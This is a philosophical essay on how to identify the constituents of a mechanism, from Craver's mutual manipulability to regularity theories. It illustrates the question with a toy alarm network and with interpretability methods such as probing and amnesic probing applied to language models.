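Craver's test distinguishes the two because it relies on the results of interventions. Its weakness is in the half where a researcher changes the phenomenon and looks for a change in the part. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that no ideal intervention of this kind is possible.

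Suppose an experimenter shows someone a familiar face, which starts both the recognition and the firing of certain neurons. If the firing is a constituent of the recognition, there are three ways in which showing the face could change both:

- It changes the recognition, which then causes the neurons to fire.
- It causes the neurons to fire, which then causes the recognition.
- It changes the recognition and the firing by separate routes.

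The first two options make constitution a form of causation, which Craver rejects because a whole and its parts are not distinct events. Only the third option remains, and it makes showing the face a fat-handed intervention rather than an ideal one. The same argument applies to every other cause of the recognition.

The "separate routes" here are separate only because recognition and firing are different things and neither causes the other. They need not be two physical pathways. Many experiments are fat-handed in a more ordinary way. In *Type-I nNOS neurons orchestrate cortical neural activity and vasomotion*, researchers destroyed a small class of nitric-oxide-producing neurons in mice. The blood-flow response to prolonged whisker stimulation shrank, but slow electrical activity in the cortex also weakened. If the mice had performed a task worse afterwards, either change might have been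 responsible.

In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) use this difference in their reply. Fat-handedness is normally a problem because either of the two things an intervention changes could be responsible for the result. A whole and its constituents are not competing explanations in this way, since changing the whole necessarily changes some of its constituents. Still, Craver and colleagues accept that parts and wholes can't cause changes in each other, and they redescribe the experiments so that none requires such causation.

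### Matched experiments

Their main example is the worm *C. elegans*, which moves backwards when something touches its head. Craver and colleagues treat this phenomenon as a process that leads from an input, the touch, to an output, the backward movement. To change the phenomenon "from the top", an experimenter simply touches the worm's head. A part, such as a touch-sensitive neuron, is a constituent if it meets all of these conditions:

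- *Inhibition*: when the experimenter provides the input but prevents the part's activity, the output changes or doesn't occur.
- *Stimulation*: when the experimenter activates the part, the output occurs.
- *Activation*: when the experimenter provides the input and the output follows, the part is also active.
- *Matching*: the part's activity is of the same kind in all these experiments, and its strength falls within overlapping ranges.

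The matching condition prevents researchers from combining unrelated results. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing the head can't kill it. The condition also applies to blood flow. Blocking an artery may stop a person from recognising faces, but it takes blood flow far below its resting level, while the task raises it above that level. The ranges don't overlap, so the effect of the blockage is not evidence that the task-related increase is a constituent.

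The increase in blood flow meets the activation condition, because it occurs when a person sees and names a face. If Craver's prediction is right, the increase fails the inhibition condition. It presumably fails the stimulation condition too, since widening someone's arterioles is unlikely to make them name a face.

Craver and colleagues present their conditions only as sufficient for being a constituent. A kidney fails the inhibition condition because the other kidney takes over, and the bottom bracket of a bicycle fails the stimulation condition because nobody can make a bicycle move by activating its bracket. Craver and colleagues still count both as constituents. Baumgartner and Casini object that failing the test therefore never shows that a part is irrelevant. The new criterion can't exclude blood flow, which Craver had used mutual manipulability to exclude in 2007.

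Even the older test is less decisive than Craver's use of it suggests. Under its official wording, a part is irrelevant if changing the part doesn't affect the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon doesn't affect the part. Craver and colleagues confirm that if only one of these changes has an effect, the part's relevance remains undecided. The test therefore never excluded the increase in blood flow, since starting a task changes blood flow.

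Craver and colleagues can also exclude the increase in blood flow by distinguishing the test from what it tests for, which is whether a part lies *causally between* the input and the output. If the increase has no effect on the person's answer, it isn't causally between seeing the face and naming it, whatever the matched experiments can establish. This is a reasonable answer to the blood-flow case. But as Baumgartner and Casini point out, finding constituents then becomes the ordinary problem of finding causal relations between an input and an output, and constitution is no longer a separate relation.

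The answer also fits badly with the bicycle bracket, because pedalling doesn't cause the bracket to do anything. Baumgartner and Casini argue that if such standing conditions count as constituents, gravity and a moderate temperature should count too. One could accept only conditions inside the system that performs the activity, but Craver and colleagues no longer define a phenomenon by such a system. This limit also wouldn't exclude the brain's steady blood supply, which is inside the brain.

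### A part that passes every test

Baumgartner and Casini also argue that a part can pass the matched experiments even though it carries no influence from input to output. Their example is abstract, but a machine with an input button, an output bell and two internal switches, P and Q, has the same structure. Pressing the button always turns on Q, and a dial with three settings determines what else happens.

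| Dial | When P is on | When the bell rings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | always, unless someone forces it off | when P and Q are both on |
| 2 | only when someone forces it on | when P is on |
| 3 | when someone presses the button | when Q is on |

An experimenter who doesn't know about the dial might happen to test P at a different setting each time. With the dial at 1, pressing the button rings the bell unless the experimenter forces P off, so P passes the inhibition test. With the dial at 2, forcing P on rings the bell, so P passes the stimulation test. With the dial at 3, pressing the button turns on P and the bell rings, so P passes the activation test. P is either on or off each time, so the experiments match.

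Yet the button never rings the bell through P. At setting 1, P is on whether or not anyone presses the button. At setting 2, the button doesn't affect P. At setting 3, the button turns on P, but the bell responds only to Q.

How damaging this is depends on what "causally between" means. The button can affect P, and P can affect the bell, so P lies on a causal path in a loose sense. But Craver and colleagues say a cause must produce its effect through a continuous process, and no such process runs through P. Baumgartner and Casini illustrate the difference with finasteride, a drug that lowers testosterone. Hair grows if testosterone falls below a threshold. If the drug can't lower it that far, the drug affects testosterone and testosterone affects hair, but the drug doesn't make hair grow by this route.

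A better test leaves the dial alone and holds Q in the state it would have had without the press. Pressing the button then makes no difference to the bell at any setting, so P carries no influence. Craver's 2007 account also contained a partial remedy, because it required both manipulations to work in the conditions relevant to the explanation. If the matched experiments all had to use the same dial setting, P would fail at least one of them, whatever that setting was.

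The same caution applies to blood flow. Evidence that mental tasks increase it comes from healthy people and animals, while evidence that blood vessels influence neurons comes partly from brain slices and from people breathing carbon dioxide. Both influences could be real even if there is no condition in which a task affects neurons through blood flow.

### Horizontal surgicality

In *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020) accept that interventions on a phenomenon are always fat-handed, but look for a kind that is still informative. They arrange a phenomenon's parts in levels, with its direct parts on one level, the parts of those parts on the next, and so on. An intervention on a part is *horizontally surgical* if it directly changes at most one part on each level and any change in the phenomenon happens at the same moment as the change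 in the part. They prove that if such an intervention changes both the part and the phenomenon, the part is a constituent.

Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of a needle that pricks a rat's hippocampus while the rat navigates a water maze. The prick simultaneously changes the oxygen level in a blood vessel and the way the hippocampus maps the rat's surroundings. Suppose that the oxygen level isn't a constituent of the mapping. The mapping can't change unless some constituent on the same level as the oxygen changes at that moment, such as the firing of certain neurons. Baumgartner and colleagues assume that simultaneous changes can't cause one another, so the needle must have changed both the oxygen level and the firing directly. The prick therefore wasn't horizontally surgical, and the experiment doesn't show that the oxygen level is a constituent.

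If the needle acts only on the neurons, and the neurons then act on the vessel, the change in the blood comes too late, so the half-second delay in the blood-flow response is useful evidence. But the proof relies on an assumption that Baumgartner had challenged in his work on causation, using the example of a lead ball that makes a hollow in a cushion. A by-product that changed at exactly the same time as its cause would be a counterexample.

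Horizontal surgicality is only a sufficient condition, so, like the matched experiments, it can't exclude blood flow by itself. Baumgartner and colleagues consider turning it into a full definition, on which a part is a constituent only if a horizontally surgical intervention on it could change the phenomenon. They warn that such an intervention might be impossible for some constituents, just as nobody can intervene on the moon without disturbing anything else that affects the tides.

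The condition is hardest to apply if Moore and Cao are right. Suppose that light widens an arteriole, nearby neurons respond a second later, and the animal then detects a faint touch it would otherwise have missed. If the detection consists only of neural activity, it changed a second after the blood flow did, and the intervention wasn't horizontally surgical. If the detection also includes the change in blood flow, the two changed at the same time. A researcher would therefore have to know whether blood flow is a constituent of the phenomenon before deciding when the phenomenon changed.

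## A small network with units that copy the answer and pass nothing on

In a small artificial network, unlike in a brain, you can work out on paper what each unit contributes. The network below is a made-up example, not one from the literature. It has four inputs, x1 to x4, each either 0 or 1, and five hidden units, h1 to h5, between the inputs and the output. Some of the hidden units use the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

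- h1 and h2 both compute ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which is 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, and otherwise 0.
- h3 copies x3.
- h4 computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2·x4 − 1).
- h5 copies x4.

The output is h1 + h3. The connections from h2, h4 and h5 to the output have a weight of zero, so these units add nothing to it. A unit or an output is active if its value is above 0.

Suppose the network controls an alarm. x1 means that a door is open, x2 that someone has set the alarm, x3 that there is smoke, and x4 that a technician is servicing the system. The siren sounds when the output is active, which happens if a door is open while the alarm is set, or if there is smoke. The phenomenon is the network's detection of these dangers, and the siren is its outward sign. Only h1 and h3 affect the output. h2 detects an intruder exactly as h1 does, h4 responds to an intruder or a technician, and h5 responds to a technician,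 but these three units pass nothing on.

| Input | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | h5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
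| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
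| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The output is active on ten of the sixteen inputs. All five hidden units are inside the network and compute their values in the same run, so Harbecke's clause about overlap in space and time doesn't distinguish them. Any distinction between them has to come from the other two clauses.

### One input keeps h4 out

The active output has four minimally sufficient conditions among the hidden units: h1, h2, h3, and "h4 without h5". The last holds on inputs 13 and 15. If h4 is active and no technician is at work, there must be an intruder, so the siren sounds. Neither half is sufficient alone, because the siren is silent on input 2, where h4 is active, and on input 1, where h5 is inactive.

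"h4 without h5" has the same form as "the Manchester hooter sounds and there is no drill", and pruning the list removes it for the same reason. h1 is also active on inputs 13 and 15, and on input 14, where a technician is present and there is no smoke. "h1 or h3" therefore covers all ten active outputs, while "h4 without h5, or h3" misses only input 14.

If a data set lacks input 14, both lists fit the data perfectly. The inert unit h4 then belongs to a minimally necessary list, so it counts as a constituent under Harbecke's definition. A researcher who draws sixteen inputs at random, with repeats allowed, misses input 14 about 36 per cent of the time, or about 4 per cent of the time with fifty draws. If the data come from the alarm's daily use, and technicians always switch the alarm off before they start work, input 14 never occurs.

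The input can be very rare, provided that it occurs and is recorded accurately. One correct record of input 14 among a million others would exclude h4, but an analyst who expects some faulty records might dismiss it as a mistake. Coincidence Analysis searches data tables for minimal lists of this kind. In simulations reported in *Data Imbalances in Coincidence Analysis*, Swiatczak and Baumgartner found that even extreme imbalances between common and rare values did no harm by themselves, but could substantially impair the results when some combinations were missing or the data contained errors.

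For this network, the remedy is to try all sixteen input combinations. A network with a hundred binary inputs has more than 10³⁰ combinations, too many to try.

Even the complete table excludes h4 only if the analysis ignores how active a unit is. Baumgartner and Ambühl's *Causal Modeling with Multi-Value and Fuzzy-Set Coincidence Analysis* extends the method to factors with more than two values. If we treat the sizes of h4's activity as separate values, the list "h4 is 3, or h4 is 1 without h5, or h3" fits all sixteen inputs, and none of its entries is redundant. h4 is 3 only when an intruder and a technician are both present. When it is 1, only one of them is present, and h5 shows which. Recording more detail therefore lets the inert unit back in, because its exact activity can be used with h5 to work out what h1 is doing.

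### h2 can't be eliminated

h1 and h2 have identical columns, so "h1 or h3" and "h2 or h3" fit all sixteen inputs equally well. More data of this kind will not help, since both units compute the same function of the inputs. Adding the inputs themselves to the factor frame doesn't help either.

Baumgartner and Falk define precisely how a member of a minimal list makes a difference. There must be two situations in which the factor and the outcome change together, while the rest of the factor's own condition stays in place and every other entry on the list is absent. They prove that a complete list is minimal exactly when each of its members has such a pair of situations. Inputs 1 and 13 are such a pair for h1, because h1 and the output both change from inactive to active while h3 stays inactive. The same two inputs work for h2 in the other list. But they don't support a single list that contains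 both h1 and h2, because h2 never changes while h1 stays inactive.

The table also fits a chain in which one of the two units drives the other, but the network has no connection between them. Mierau and colleagues argue that when a table fits several models, choosing between them involves pragmatic considerations such as simplicity and generality. Here neither favours h1, because the two lists are equally long and cover the same inputs.

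h1 and h2 need not have the same status. In a second network, the connections from h1 and h2 to the output could each have a weight of ½, making the output ½·h1 + ½·h2 + h3. Every number in the table, including the output, would stay the same. But h2 would now contribute as much as h1 to detecting intruders, whereas in the original network it contributes nothing. A definition that depends only on the table has to give h2 the same status in both networks, so it is wrong about one of them.

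### Switching units off

Ablation separates the two networks. In the original, setting one unit to 0 at a time has these results:

| Unit set to 0 | Inputs on which the output is no longer active |
|---|---|
| h1 | 13, 14 |
| h2 | none |
| h3 | 3, 4, 7, 8, 11, 12 |
| h4 | none |
| h5 | none |

On inputs 15 and 16, ablating h1 or h3 reduces the output from 2 to 1, and the siren still sounds.

Suppose a regularity theorist adds such runs to the original sixteen. If h1 is off on input 13, the siren is silent although h2 is active. This run differs from the ordinary run on input 13 only in h1 and the output, so any list that fits both runs must include h1. "h1 or h3" is then the only minimal list, which excludes h2 and h4, even if the analysis records the exact size of h4's activity.

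Ablation data can also have misleading gaps, because some ablations are less informative than others. If h2 is switched off on input 13, the siren still sounds, so "h2 or h3" no longer covers every case. But "h2, or h3, or h4 without h5" covers all seventeen runs, and none of its entries is redundant. With this one ablated run added to the complete on/off table, h2 still qualifies as a constituent under the regularity theory, and h4 now qualifies too. Switching h2 off on input 14 excludes both, because "h4 without h5" doesn't hold there and only h1 can account for the siren.

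Adding ablated runs to the table also has an advantage over checking whether each ablation changes the answer. In the network with weights of ½, switching off either h1 or h2 reduces the output on inputs 13 and 14 from 1 to ½, but the siren still sounds, so someone who looked only at the siren would wrongly conclude that neither unit matters. In the enlarged table, when h1 is off on input 14, only h2 can account for the siren, and when h2 is off, only h1 can. The minimal list for this table is therefore "h1, or h2, or h3", which is correct.

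Harbecke's method would allow all five hidden units into the same slice, because none of them is an effect of another. On ordinary inputs, h1 and h2 never vary independently, so an experimenter who wants to change only one of them has to override the inputs' effect on it by ablating it. Harbecke holds that further interventions "in the background" would violate homogeneity and rule out any inference, so he would have to treat the ablation as a direct change to the factor under test. This is easy to defend here, because the experimenter can print the activity of every other hidden unit and confirm that it has not changed.

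### Do ablated runs count as instances?

Harbecke's definition, unlike his method, doesn't specify which runs count. An ablated run is an actual event in which certain units are active and the siren does or doesn't sound. A theory based only on what occurs with what therefore seems to provide no reason to exclude it.

A possible reason is that the ablated network is a different network. Setting h1 to 0 has the same effect as setting all the numbers that determine its activity to 0, and most people would call the result a new network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe ablation in a similar way. They alter components that have no causal bearing on a model's behaviour and treat each altered version as a "new" model with the same interpretation as the original, meaning that the same high-level algorithm explains both.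 On this view, switching off h2 produces a new network that still detects intruders and smoke, while switching off h1 produces one that detects only smoke.

A regularity theorist could accept this and count an ablated network's runs only if that network sounds the siren on the same inputs as the original. This rule doesn't require knowing in advance which units are constituents. It is also enough for this case, because it allows the run with h2 off on input 14. Sun and Toneva's procedure would be circular in a definition, since they need to know which components lie outside the circuit before they alter them.

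Whichever ablated runs count, h2's status depends on whether they ever take place, just as the status of the coffee machine's lamp depended on whether it ever failed. If the manufacturer destroys the only copy of the network before anyone switches off a unit, h2 counts as a constituent, but if a technician ever switches off h2 on input 14, then h2 was never a constituent, even in the years before the test.

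Regularity theories of causation face a similar complaint. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, it is unclear why events far away in space and time should determine whether one giant meteor killed the dinosaurs. The complaint is more serious for the alarm because the weights already determine the result of every ablation, including those nobody carries out.

Baumgartner objects to theories that base the direction of causation on human manipulation, since volcanic eruptions on Saturn have causes and effects without human intervention. If only deliberate ablations separated h2 from h1, his objection would apply to the regularity theory of constitution too. A faulty memory chip might also switch off a unit, so the distinction between h2 and h1 would not have to depend on humans, but it would still depend on chance.

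### Weights as factors

A regularity theorist might avoid ablations by considering all networks of the same type, with the same units and connections but different weights. The weights can make a difference across these networks, but not within a single network, where they never change from run to run.

Suppose first that only the five outgoing weights vary, and that each is either 0 or 1. This gives 32 networks and, with sixteen inputs each, 512 runs. The output is active if and only if at least one active unit has an outgoing weight of 1. One minimal list therefore has five entries: "h1 is active and has weight 1", "h2 is active and has weight 1", and so on. But h1 and h2 still have identical activity in all 512 runs, so another minimal list replaces the first entry with "h2 is active and h1 has weight 1". This condition is met in the alarm whenever there is an intruder. To rule it out,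 the theorist also has to vary the incoming weights, so that h1 and h2 sometimes differ. With enough such variation, the only list left is the one that pairs each unit with its own weight.

That list includes every hidden unit, because every unit contributes in some network of the type. To find the constituents of the alarm in particular, we have to check which entries are ever met in it. "h1 is active and has weight 1" is met, and so is the corresponding entry for h3. The entries for h2, h4 and h5 are never met, because those units have a weight of 0. This correctly picks out h1 and h3 without using any causal notion. However, it adds a step to Harbecke's definition, which requires only that a factor belong to some entry on a minimal list. The added step is closer to Couch's question about what was needed on a particular occasion.

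The proposal also needs the other networks to exist. If a manufacturer installs identical weights in every alarm, there is no variation to learn from. A trained network has some actual variants, because each of the many small steps in training leaves a slightly different network. But nothing guarantees that these variants include the combinations of weights needed to separate h1 from h2, and they usually have negative weights too. If h1 has a weight of 1 and h3 a weight of −1, the two cancel on input 15, so "h1 is active and has weight 1" is no longer sufficient for the siren. Each entry would then have to include other units and their weights, which would make the entries enormously long in a large network.

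### Runs that could take place

It seems simpler to let the definition cover possible runs as well as actual ones. Then h2 is not a constituent, because the siren would be silent on input 13 if someone switched off h1, whether or not anyone ever does.

If every possible run counts, that includes runs in which someone has connected h2 to the siren. With h1 off, h2 on and no smoke, the siren would then sound in some possible runs and stay silent in others, so no regularity would be left. The theorist therefore has to keep the weights fixed while the activities vary. This restriction is clear in a network, because weights and activities are separate sets of numbers. With the weights fixed, there are 32 possible combinations of active and inactive hidden units, and "h1 or h3" is the only minimal list that fits them all. In a brain it is less obvious what to keep fixed, because activity can change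 the connections between neurons, as it does in long-term potentiation.

The drawback is that the theory no longer depends only on what happens. Baumgartner reserves the name "regularity theory" for accounts that need no notion of possibility or necessity. A theorist could instead start from directed laws, as Andreas and Günther do, but a directed law for the alarm would specify from the start that the output depends on h1 and h3, and so exclude h2.

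We can keep to actual events without assuming this much. The philosopher John Stuart Mill required causal regularities to be laws of nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his successors Frank Ramsey and David Lewis identified laws with the regularities in the system of truths that best balances simplicity and informativeness. Processors multiply activities by stored weights and add up the products. This regularity has countless instances in other networks and plausibly follows from such laws. Together with the weights stored in the alarm, it implies that the siren would be silent on input 13 with h1 off, even if nobody ever tries this.

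This seems to be the best option for someone who wants h2's status to depend only on actual regularities. But it abandons the idea that a minimal list for the phenomenon identifies its constituents. A general fact about how processors work, together with the zero in the alarm's memory, now excludes h2. The encyclopedia also notes that the balance between simplicity and informativeness may depend partly on how we prefer to organise our knowledge. This matters little for simple arithmetic, which would presumably belong to any reasonable system.

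### Reading the weights

If a zero weight is stored in the alarm's memory, we can also look it up. The full formula for the output is 1·h1 + 0·h2 + 1·h3 + 0·h4 + 0·h5. We can use it to tell which units contribute and to predict the result of every ablation without running the network. It also distinguishes the alarm from the network in which h1 and h2 each have a weight of ½.

The formula settles whether h2, h4 and h5 contribute because these units have no other route to the output. But a nonzero weight doesn't prove that a unit contributes. A unit that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) could have a large outgoing weight and still contribute nothing, since it is never active on these inputs. So one has to know which inputs can occur as well as the weights.

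Large networks are much harder to interpret. Training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, so most units have at least a slight influence on the output. That influence also passes through many layers. In a network with three hidden layers of a thousand units each, a unit in the first layer has a million paths to a single output. Its contribution along each path depends on which later units are active, and the contributions may cancel. Some units also respond to several unrelated concepts, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) mentions as a further obstacle to interpreting the components of language models.

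Their experiments show that even a very small trained network can be ambiguous. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then listed every circuit in the network and ran each one with all other units and connections removed. Of these circuits, 85 gave the right answer every time.

Some of this variety is harmless. In the alarm, a set of hidden units gives the right answer on its own if and only if it includes h1 and h3. Adding any of the other three units changes nothing, so there are eight such sets, and the smallest is the true mechanism. In the network with weights of ½, twelve sets work, those with h3 and at least one of h1 and h2. Two are tied for smallest, "h1 and h3" and "h2 and h3", and each leaves out either h1 or h2, though both contribute equally to the answer. Méloux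 and colleagues likewise found that choosing the circuit with the fewest parts didn't single out one explanation in their networks.

The ambiguity grew with the network's size. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits from 38 to 910,000, although the count left out the larger circuits. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers, with three units each, contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the computation. The first layers were too large to search completely.

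Sun and Toneva suggest getting around the problem of size by testing whether a large model shares its interpretation with a small one and, if it does, studying only the small one. They report that two Pythia language models, one more than fifteen times the size of the other, share an interpretation for the simple task of completing a sentence with the right name. This could tell researchers what algorithm the larger model uses, but models that share an algorithm can still have quite different inert parts. So a test that finds the alarm equivalent to a version without h2 doesn't show whether the alarm contains a unit like h2, or which unit it is.

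## Information that a language model holds but does not use

In the alarm network, h5's activity shows whether a technician is at work but has no effect on the siren. Language models may contain many parts like this. They have too many weights for anyone to check by hand, so researchers often start by finding out what information a model's activity contains. They do this with a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activity.

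Suppose the property is tense. Researchers run the model on thousands of sentences labelled "past" or "present" and record one layer's activity for each sentence as a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. The simplest probe, a *linear* probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and outputs "past" if the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probe's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences. If half of these are in the past tense, guessing would score 50 per cent, so a score of 83 per cent means that the layer's activity differs systematically between the two tenses.

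A probe's success shows a regularity between a layer's activity and a property of the input. It is no evidence that later layers respond to that property, since the probe would score just as well if someone cut every connection leading out of the layer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right apparatus, one might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but this wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

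### Control tasks

A high score might also reflect what the probe memorised during its own training. If the activity merely identifies each word, a probe can learn word by word that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that many early probing methods seemed to extract more information from lists of random numbers assigned to words than from a trained model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking a probe by comparing its accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a control task. They called the difference the probe's *selectivity*. Their real task was to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising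 them.

They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was therefore 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units lowered the score on the random labels to 80.6 per cent and barely affected the score on parts of speech.

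*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats a probe's high selectivity as a sign that the activity genuinely encodes the property. But even a perfectly selective probe doesn't show what happens after the layer it examines.

### Properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that are useless for their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help a network choose the answer. They trained one network on these pairs and another on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, then probed both for tense. For one type of network, the probe scored 82.79 per cent on the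 network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.93 per cent on the one trained on mixed tenses. The results for singular and plural subjects were similar.

Most of this information came from the initial numbers representing each word, which earlier training on a different task had produced. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random numbers instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 64 per cent, but still depended little on whether tense had varied in the training pairs.

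They also built an artificial task, in which a network receives two strings of letters and decides whether they begin with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c* into the strings according to four different rules:

| Data set | Strings that contain *c* |
|---|---|
| Noise | a random half of all strings |
| Uncorrelated | first strings that begin with *a* |
| Partial | all strings that begin with *a* |
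| Full | both strings, whenever they begin with the same letter |

A probe could detect *c* well above chance in all four cases, even when *c* was pure noise. Networks with fewer units encoded *c* less well, which suggests that large networks retain irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

### Which clauses an unused feature satisfies

The four data sets provide a test of Harbecke's definition of constitution. Ravichander and colleagues don't establish whether their networks used *c*, so suppose that a network solves the task perfectly from the first letters alone. It has one feature that is active when the first string begins with *a*, and another that is active when the second string does. A third feature, φ, is active when the first string contains *c*, but nothing later in the network responds to φ. The phenomenon is the network's recognition that the two strings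 begin with the same letter.

Clause (iii) doesn't exclude φ, because φ is active inside the network during the same run. Whether φ satisfies the other two clauses depends on the data:

- In the noise data, φ varies independently of the first letters. Any condition that is sufficient for the phenomenon remains sufficient without φ, so φ fails clause (i) and therefore also clause (ii).
- In the full data, φ is active exactly when the two strings begin with the same letter. It is sufficient by itself and covers every case, so it satisfies both clauses.
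- In the uncorrelated and partial data, φ is active exactly when the first string begins with *a*. "φ is active and the second string's feature is active" is therefore sufficient for the phenomenon, and neither member is redundant. With "neither feature is active", which covers strings that both begin with *b*, it forms a minimally necessary list. φ satisfies both clauses again.

The uncorrelated case is the most surprising, because *c* appears equally often with both answers and so cannot predict the answer alone. It becomes informative when combined with the second string's first letter, because φ then duplicates the feature the network uses, as h2 duplicated h1 in the alarm.

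φ is equally readable in all four cases, so the regularity theory doesn't infer use from readability. Its mistake is to count φ as a constituent if φ happens to vary with something the network uses. Data in which *c* and the first letters occurred in every combination would correct this, but such data are hard to find in ordinary language. A plural subject, for example, usually comes with a plural verb.

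The definition also requires regularities without exceptions, but real probes make errors. A feature only loosely correlated with the output therefore fails clause (i), unless further conditions account for every exception. This requirement excludes many idle features, but it may also exclude features that contribute to an output without guaranteeing it.

### Removing a property

The obvious way to test whether a model uses a property is to remove the information about that property from the model's activity. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for doing this. Researchers train a linear probe to predict the property from a layer's activity, then delete the one or more *directions* the probe relies on. A direction is a particular weighted combination of the layer's numbers. They train a new probe on what remains and repeat the process until no linear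 probe does better than always guessing the most common label. They then check how well the model still performs.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. In the experiment below, the word to be predicted was visible in the input, so BERT only had to reproduce it. As a control, they also removed an equal number of random directions. All figures are percentages.

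| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct before removal | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.50 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.53 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
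| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase more accurately than it could detect grammatical relations, but removing the information about phrases did not harm the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal across the six properties they tested. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the two results for phrases show that a probe can detect a property the model does not need.

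The large drops are harder to interpret. Removing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 directions, and deleting 738 random ones reduced accuracy almost as much. Elazar and colleagues therefore added another control. They gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Accuracy returned to 92.68 per cent for fine-grained parts of speech but reached only 73.78 per cent for grammatical relations, so the procedure had evidently also removed something else.

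In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment and compared the original procedure with two more precise ones. Both delete only one direction per label, or 41 for grammatical relations. With the original procedure, word accuracy fell from 94.12 to 8.74 per cent, and removing the same number of random directions lowered it further, to 4.67 per cent. With the more precise methods, accuracy fell only to 79.49 or 86.82 per cent, depending on the method, while random removal left it at almost 94 per cent. BERT therefore does seem to use grammatical relations, but most of the original drop came from damage to other information.

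In Harbecke's terms, the original procedure violates homogeneity, because the runs before and after removal differ in more than the factor under test. Greater precision reduces this problem but may not eliminate it. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model may not represent parts of speech separately from other properties of the text. If two properties always depend on the same directions, removing one also removes the other. There is then only one activity, which researchers can describe in two ways, and there may be no definite answer to which property the model uses.

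### When removal leaves the information behind

Deleting too little can also mislead. Many researchers delete only the one direction that their probe found and, if the model still performs well, conclude that it didn't need the property. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested this shortcut on small networks that had to track something in a sequence, such as the number of open brackets. After deleting the direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained. In one network, the old and new probes both scored 100 per cent, and in another they scored 98.7 and 98.8 per cent.

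Jiang explains this with an activity that consists of two numbers, both equal to some value y. If the probe uses the first number and the model uses the second, deleting the first disables the probe but doesn't change the model's performance, even though that performance depends entirely on y.

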